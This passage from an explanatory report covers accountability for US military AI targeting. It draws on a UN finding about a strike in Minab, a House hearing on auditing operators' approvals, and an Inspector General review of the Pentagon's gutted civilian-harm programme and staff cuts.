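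A UN fact-finding mission separately concluded that month that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm what the building was, and that this was worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. On this reasoning, accurate software would have been no defence, because the duty to verify covers the data that people feed into it. The mission's report is not binding.

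### Audits and missing data on civilian deaths

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard five witnesses on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, among the witnesses. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Mysyshyn discussed the button a person presses to approve a recommendation, and Chapa discussed auditing decisions afterwards.

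Decision records should let investigators audit both the operator's judgement and the software. A log of button presses proves that the operator approved a strike, but not that she examined anything first. To audit her judgement, investigators need to know what she saw and how long she looked at it. They also need to know what the strike hit so that they can count the software's errors.

The Defense Department had begun building a system to collect that last kind of information. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon drew up a plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan called for a shared data platform with standard incident reports. In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on the plan's progress.

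By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four, and the platform was on course to open that October. Then two senior officials proposed drastic cuts. Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding the platform, the steering committee stopped meeting and many of the staff left. The Pentagon had not fully met any of the eleven objectives by the deadline in September 2025. The inspector general blamed earlier problems too, including slow hiring and poor guidance from the committee. The Joint Staff disputed some of these conclusions but supplied no new evidence.

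The evaluation covered the civilian-harm programme, not AI, but several of its findings matter for testing targeting software in use. The platform would have helped to connect strikes with their consequences. The plan also called for standardising the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty, but the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work on this met its purpose. Without a common vocabulary, "probable" on a target file may mean different things to the analyst who writes it and the commander who reads it. The Army also stopped funding instructors for red teams, groups that look for errors in a plan, including mistaken targets.

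Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site in Minab. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and commanders had not involved it in the planning. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A review would normally have included mapping the civilians in the area, which checks the data rather than the model.

The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The centre also developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection",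 but without accuracy tests nobody can tell how many schools either tool would overlook.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. He also said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The number of investigations leaves out mistakes that nobody investigates, so it is not enough to calculate an error rate. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran that harmed civilians, but not all of them are targeting errors, because a lawful strike on a correctly identified target can kill civilians.

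The inspector general recommended a plan for the Pentagon to comply with the law on civilian casualties. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed that the plan was necessary, although The Advocate reports that he had proposed restarting the civilian-protection programme in an April memo. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in late September that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and suggested that this may have led to faulty operations.
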